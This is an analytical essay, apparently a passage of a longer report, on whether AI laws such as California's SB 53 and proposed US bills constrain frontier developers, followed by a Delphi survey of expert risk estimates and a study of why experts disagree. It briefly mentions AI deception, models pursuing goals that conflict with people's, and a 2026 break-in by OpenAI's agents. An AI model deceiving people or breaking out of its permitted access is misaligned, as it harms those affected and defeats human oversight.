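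SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework, which seems to give company rules the sanction they lacked. But the developer writes the framework and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, to meet such requirements. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticises the compliance framework as weaker than the policy and says it contains nothing binding about internal use. Amodei defends it as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, a developer can keep its more ambitious promises in a document that the state doesn't enforce.

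The fines in the state laws are small relative to the revenue of the companies they cover. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a first fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a developer's yearly revenue. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, it is 0.005%.

Suppose that a developer expects to gain *G* by breaking a rule, that the chance of getting caught is *p* and that the fine is *F*. The fine alone will deter the developer only if

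*p* × *F* > *G*.

If a safety requirement would delay a product worth $10 million a week by one week, breaking the rule would be cheaper than complying, even if the developer were certain to be caught and fined $1 million. Bad publicity, lawsuits and lost customers could cost much more than the fine, and they probably account for most of the deterrent effect. The European fine could be much larger, up to $600 million for the company with $20 billion in revenue, and the European Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since August 2026.

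There is little direct evidence yet that these laws have changed how developers build or release models. The New York and Illinois laws haven't taken effect. The most visible result so far is more documentation, some of which companies were already publishing. The Commerce Department's June order, a form of export control that didn't depend on any of the laws in the table, changed Anthropic's conduct immediately. Officials had the authority to issue it, knew which models they were worried about and could impose a sanction that Anthropic took seriously. Officials using this power could still choose the wrong model or act for the wrong reason.

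### Models below the threshold

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold in SB 53. Some of the models below the threshold advanced the frontier of AI capabilities.

The threshold therefore missed some of the models it was meant to cover. Anthropic probably still counts as a frontier developer, because a company needs to train only one model above the threshold. But duties that apply to each frontier model, such as publishing a report before release, may not cover its models below the threshold. A rival that had trained only efficient models could escape the law altogether, however capable those models were.

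Progress in training methods makes this worse. Suppose that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two thirds each year. A model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train today would take about 7 × 10^25 next year and fall outside California's definition, although it would be just as dangerous.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a threshold ten times lower. On the same assumptions, developers could train an equivalent model below this threshold after three years. But the Act also lets the Commission designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities.

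Legislators had good reason to base their thresholds on computing power, since a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins and the figure is hard to dispute. Capabilities are a more direct measure of danger, but Anthropic dropped its pause commitment partly because it couldn't tell when models had passed its capability thresholds. A law could require an assessment when a model either exceeds the computing threshold or performs well enough on agreed tests, though developers would then have a reason to argue about the tests.

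### Three proposals in Congress

Members of the US Congress have proposed giving federal officials the authority that the state laws lack. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, none of which had become law by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

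The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards, so officials would have to decide case by case what was too dangerous. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model. Under a power to block, a developer can release a model unless an official objects in time, so a slow regulator has little influence. Under an approval rule, the same delay keeps the model inside the company. Neither would necessarily help with a model that the developer uses only internally.

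The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to meeting the conditions on paper. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, giving officials their own source of information. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and the government could limit how fast capabilities grow. But most of the measures would take 18 months to start, as long as the entire dangerous period in the AI Futures Project's full-speed scenario.

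Anthropic has tried to influence this legislation. Mowshowitz describes a leaked draft bill from the company as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. The draft would have overridden much state law, and Calvin argues that the government would have found it extremely hard to block a model under it. Amodei concedes that Anthropic could have handled the draft better, but points out that the company supported SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular and publicly asked for the government to have the power to block releases. A developer that sincerely wants regulation can also prefer rules that rarely apply to its own models.

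### When the government opposes a developer's limits

Governments can also use their power to weaken a company's restrictions. Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

Courts have disagreed about whether the government could lawfully designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's parallel designation under a different law. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence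 its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The dispute is some of the best evidence that a developer will keep a limit even when doing so hurts it. Amodei says that Anthropic's public stance could have seriously damaged the company's future. The dispute also shows how a government can increase the harm to a developer that keeps its limits. Another developer that saw what happened to Anthropic might decide not to set such limits, and nobody would hear about that decision.

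The court's reasoning creates a more general problem. People who worry about loss of control want developers to be able to restrict or switch off a model after supplying it to a customer. An army has reason to fear that a supplier could do this during a war. If governments avoid suppliers that keep such control, developers will have an incentive to give it up, and the military alone will be responsible for stopping a dangerous military system.

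### Whether these rules protect jobs

None of these rules limits how many workers AI may replace. Mass unemployment wouldn't meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophe. Anthropic's August risk report covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended model behavior, but employers that replace staff with AI usually do so deliberately.

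The EU AI Act comes closer to addressing job displacement, because it treats AI systems that help employers hire, promote or dismiss people as high-risk and requires employers to tell workers before using such systems on them. But these provisions cover how employers use AI to evaluate workers, so an employer could follow all of them and still automate a whole department.

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that could fully automate the work of large teams of top researchers. The company watches for this because rapid research could threaten international security. Crossing the threshold would call for better security, closer monitoring and an outside review, but the policy contains no commitments to the researchers whose work the AI could then do.

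## What experts predict with and without mitigation

Most AI laws are too new for anyone to measure whether they reduce risk, but experts can predict how much extra precautions would help. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists in AI risk for such predictions. The specialists thought modest efforts would cut the chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by almost half, and they probably expected a smaller improvement for inequality and unemployment.

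### Forecasts that depend on policy

A conditional forecast is an estimate of what will happen if some condition holds. For example, a forecaster might put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 20% if governments adopt no new rules and 12% if they do. This forecaster expects the rules to lower the chance by 8 percentage points.

A single estimate doesn't show this expectation. Suppose two people both put the risk at 10%. One thinks it will be 10% whatever governments do. The other thinks it would be 30% without new rules and 5% with them, and that governments have an 80% chance of adopting them. They disagree about whether regulation is worthwhile, even though their estimates are the same. Carlsmith's estimate of about 5% also combines beliefs about technology and institutions.

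Conditional forecasts are the most direct measure of whether people expect institutions to matter. They come close to the counterfactual test, but forecasters usually compare present institutions with better ones rather than with none. Unless told to hold AI capabilities fixed, forecasters may also assume that new rules would slow AI down. If they think governments would act only after a serious accident, they could see a world with new rules as more dangerous than one without.

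### How the experts made their estimates

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts anonymously answer the same questions several times and see one another's answers and reasons between rounds. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. Participants came from 37 countries, and each needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications. Of these participants, 214 completed every round.

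The study covered 24 risks, and experts estimated the severity of only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was over the next five years. The points they gave to the catastrophic level are their estimated probability of catastrophe. Catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or less tangible harm on a huge scale, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

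The experts made predictions for two scenarios: business as usual, and "pragmatic mitigations", in which companies and governments make practical, cost-effective efforts to address the risks.

The table shows the average answers for six risks. The proportional falls are calculated from the published figures, some of which are rounded.

| Risk | Catastrophe under business as usual (95% confidence interval) | With pragmatic mitigations | Fall in percentage points | Proportional fall |
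|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% | 10 | 44% |
| People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% | 9 | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% | 7 | 39% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | About 17% | 9% | 8 | 47% |
| Competition that leads to unsafe AI | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% | 10 | 58% |
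| Inequality and unemployment | Probably 11–19% | 11% | Probably under 8 | Probably under 42% |

The figures for inequality and unemployment are partly inferred. Saeri and colleagues list the largest falls in probability, which were 8 to 10 points, and this risk isn't among them. If its probability fell by less than 8 points to 11%, it started below about 19%.

The experts didn't expect mitigation to make any of the 24 risks negligible. Under business as usual, they gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. With mitigation, they still put five above 10% and all 24 at 5% or more.

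Adding these estimates up would be a mistake because the categories overlap. An AI-designed virus, for example, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining the estimates for this reason. Combining 18 risks that each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe would give an 85% chance of at least one, but only if the risks were independent.

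### Does mitigation help less with jobs?

The experts seem to have expected mitigation to reduce the risks of inequality and unemployment somewhat less than most of the catastrophic risks in the table. The project's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that some risks persist because of economic forces such as competition, the replacement of human labour and market concentration. Safeguards on AI models can't do much about these causes, so governments may need labour protections and competition policy as well.

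This explanation is plausible for jobs but doesn't fit all the results. Competition between developers is as much a feature of the economy as unemployment, yet it had the largest proportional fall in the table. Perhaps the experts thought a few developers would be easier to regulate than thousands of employers.

The evidence that experts expected mitigation to help more with some risks than others is weak. The confidence intervals under business as usual extend about five to seven points either side of the average, while the falls for dangerous capabilities and power centralisation differ by only about three. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a difference, because the same experts answered for both scenarios and their answers may have moved together. Tests that paired each expert's two answers found a clear improvement with mitigation for all 24 risks, but they don't show whether experts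 expected a larger improvement for some risks than others.

The experts' average severity ratings suggest that any difference is small. On the scale from 1 to 5, mitigation lowered expected harm by 0.36 to 0.53 points, depending on the risk, so the risk that improved least still improved about two thirds as much as the one that improved most. Other researchers could compare the reductions directly using the data that Saeri and colleagues have published.

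The 10% line also exaggerates the contrast. With mitigation, experts put inequality and unemployment just above the line at 11%, and AI pursuing its own goals just below it at 9%. Saeri and colleagues use 10% only as a convenient reference level, and a slightly different definition of catastrophe could have moved several risks across it.

Risks that start higher can fall by more percentage points. If mitigation halved every risk, one that started at 20% would fall by 10 points and one that started at 12% by only 6, even though the mitigation had worked equally well on both. Comparing proportional falls avoids this problem. It also narrows the gap between weapons and power centralisation, whose risks fall by 43% and 39% respectively.

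### A low threshold for economic catastrophe

The study's definition of catastrophe suits some risks better than others. Its ten kinds of harm include deaths, damage to infrastructure, and loss of privacy, but not loss of work. An expert thinking about unemployment would probably have counted it as financial loss, whose top level begins at $100 billion.

A total of $100 billion is a low threshold for job losses. It would be reached if two million people each lost $50,000 in wages. This would be a serious recession in a small country, but far more people lost their jobs in many past recessions worldwide. The scale also describes this level as "economic collapse", which is much worse. An expert who went by the dollar figure could reasonably give a far higher probability than one who went by the description.

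The threshold matters for comparing the two risks. A million deaths is a catastrophe by almost any standard, though far from extinction. The 11% for inequality and unemployment might include outcomes that a government could repair with a few years of generous benefits. It also covers worse working conditions and growing inequality among people who keep their jobs, not only displacement.

Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it after a trial because cybercrime and similar harms already cost more than that. The change left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion has no level. They acknowledge that harms on the same level may not be equally bad, and that the scale may make sudden security disasters easier to imagine than gradual economic change.

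### What the experts may have had in mind

Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of mitigation short. They feared that a more specific one, such as spending a certain percentage of GDP, would distract experts with numbers whose practical meaning was unclear. As a result, nobody knows which policies the experts were judging. One expert might have imagined better testing of AI models, and another a treaty.

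The vagueness of "efforts to address risks from AI" is a particular problem for predictions about unemployment. An expert who took the phrase to mean safety testing would expect little effect on jobs, however useful an automation tax or stronger works councils might be. The effect of dismissal costs in Fofanah's simulation suggests that a specific labour rule could have a much larger effect than experts would expect from unspecified mitigation.

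"Business as usual" has also changed since the survey, whose last round ended before California's Senate Bill 53 took effect and before the European Commission could enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Some experts may have counted these laws as existing practice and others as new mitigation. The survey also came before the break-in by OpenAI's agents in 2026, which might have changed opinions about both the danger and the companies' ability to contain it.

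The comparison also covers only five years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform work over decades, so a forecast that ends in 2030 can't show whether institutions would protect jobs over that longer period.

### Beliefs instead of measured effects

The experts knew a lot about AI risk, but they had no track record of accurate forecasting. Saeri and colleagues point out that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than "superforecasters", people whose past predictions have been unusually accurate. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues, especially about the risks they chose to study.

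Such a bias would affect the size of the risks more than the proportional reductions from mitigation. If the experts overestimated every risk by a factor of two, the true figures for dangerous capabilities would be about 11% without mitigation and 6% with it. Mitigation would then lower the risk by about 5 points instead of 10, but the proportional reduction would still be 44%. However, an expert who is too pessimistic about AI might also be too optimistic about regulation, in which case neither the point reduction nor the proportional one would be reliable.

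Averages can hide very different opinions. If four experts gave a risk a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and a fifth gave it 80%, the average would be 20%, which is far from any of their estimates. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed sharply about the chance of the worst outcomes, particularly from misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation, for which there are no past cases to count.

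Peter Slattery, one of the study's authors, describes the results as a guide to what deserves attention. "We're not saying these things are definitely going to happen," he tells Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. That seems right, because the study is good evidence that specialists expect even modest mitigation to help, but it can't show that they are correct.

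### How other forecasts compare

In another conditional forecast, the AI Futures Project judged that strict regulation could cut the risk from 75% to about 40%. That is a proportional fall of 47%, the same as the Delphi experts' figure for AI pursuing its own goals. The match is probably a coincidence, because the project started from a much higher risk and had much stricter rules in mind. Gan's model gives a larger fall, from 75% to 8%, but it assumes perfect enforcement.

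Forecasting tournaments, which ask many people to predict the same events, have produced much lower estimates of the risk. Saeri and colleagues cite the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which participants gave roughly a 3% chance of AI causing human extinction this century. For AI catastrophes by 2030, estimates from such tournaments ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. But the threshold for a catastrophe was about 800 million deaths, compared with one million in the Delphi study, so it's impossible to tell from these estimates which group was more worried. The tournament figures are also single estimates, so it's unclear how much participants were relying on institutions to prevent a catastrophe.

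### Why people disagree about AI risk

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) looks for the sources of disagreement about AI in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, recorded between 2018 and 2026. It uses language models to break each guest's argument into premises, then compares optimists with pessimists to find where their premises conflict. If the disagreement came mainly from different opinions of institutions, better evidence about regulators could settle much of it.

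The table shows what the underlying disagreements were about. It leaves out any disagreement that would disappear if the two people resolved another one first. The figures for definitions are the remainder after subtracting the others.

| What people disagreed about | Existential risk | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| What will happen | 25.7% | 47.8% |
| Present or past facts | 19.0% | 7.5% |
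| Values | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Definitions | About 4% | Less than 1% |

This analysis doesn't treat institutional speed as a separate category, because a belief about it can be a forecast or a claim about causes. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for instance, expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to add safeguards at each stage. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks permanent control is impossible because AI will keep modifying itself. They disagree partly about whether people can keep up, but Yampolskiy would still think permanent control impossible if regulators moved faster.

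The disagreement about jobs between Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio is closer to one about institutions. Both expect AI to eliminate jobs. Altman thinks this will make society richer and isn't concerned, while Dalio thinks inequality will grow unless governments have a serious plan. They also disagree about values, since Dalio believes a change can justify urgent help for the people it harms even if it benefits people on average.

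Koçak and colleagues also grouped the arguments by how they work, which gives a rough idea of how often they involve institutional speed. Among pessimists about existential risk, 20 of 115 arguments depended on technology advancing faster than human oversight, safety work or governance. Among pessimists about employment, 5 of 37 depended on disruption outpacing schools, retraining and other institutions. Among optimists about employment, 5 arguments relied on retraining and policy to manage the change, while 18 relied on AI taking over routine tasks and moving people to better work.

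Beliefs about institutional speed therefore explain some of the disagreement, but probably not most of it. The counts are only a rough guide, because other arguments may assume slow or fast institutions without making this their main point. Podcast guests also aren't a representative sample of experts, and some of the interviews long predate today's AI. Two doctoral students checked the language models' extraction of 200 arguments and had no reservations about 196, but this didn't test whether the models had sorted the disagreements correctly.

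Discussion may not be enough to resolve disagreements about AI risk. Koçak and colleagues cite a separate project in which experts with opposing opinions discussed the risk for months but changed their minds very little. Their disagreements also came mostly from different forecasts and beliefs about causes, not different values.

Conditional forecasts could make discussions of AI risk more useful by separating the size of the risk from the effect of a policy. Suppose an optimist thinks a rule would cut the risk from 2% to 1%, and a pessimist thinks it would cut it from 40% to 20%. They agree that the rule would halve the risk, although the pessimist would accept much greater drawbacks to have it. A second pessimist who put the risk at 40% with or without the rule would disagree with the first about institutions, even if they had the same beliefs about AI.
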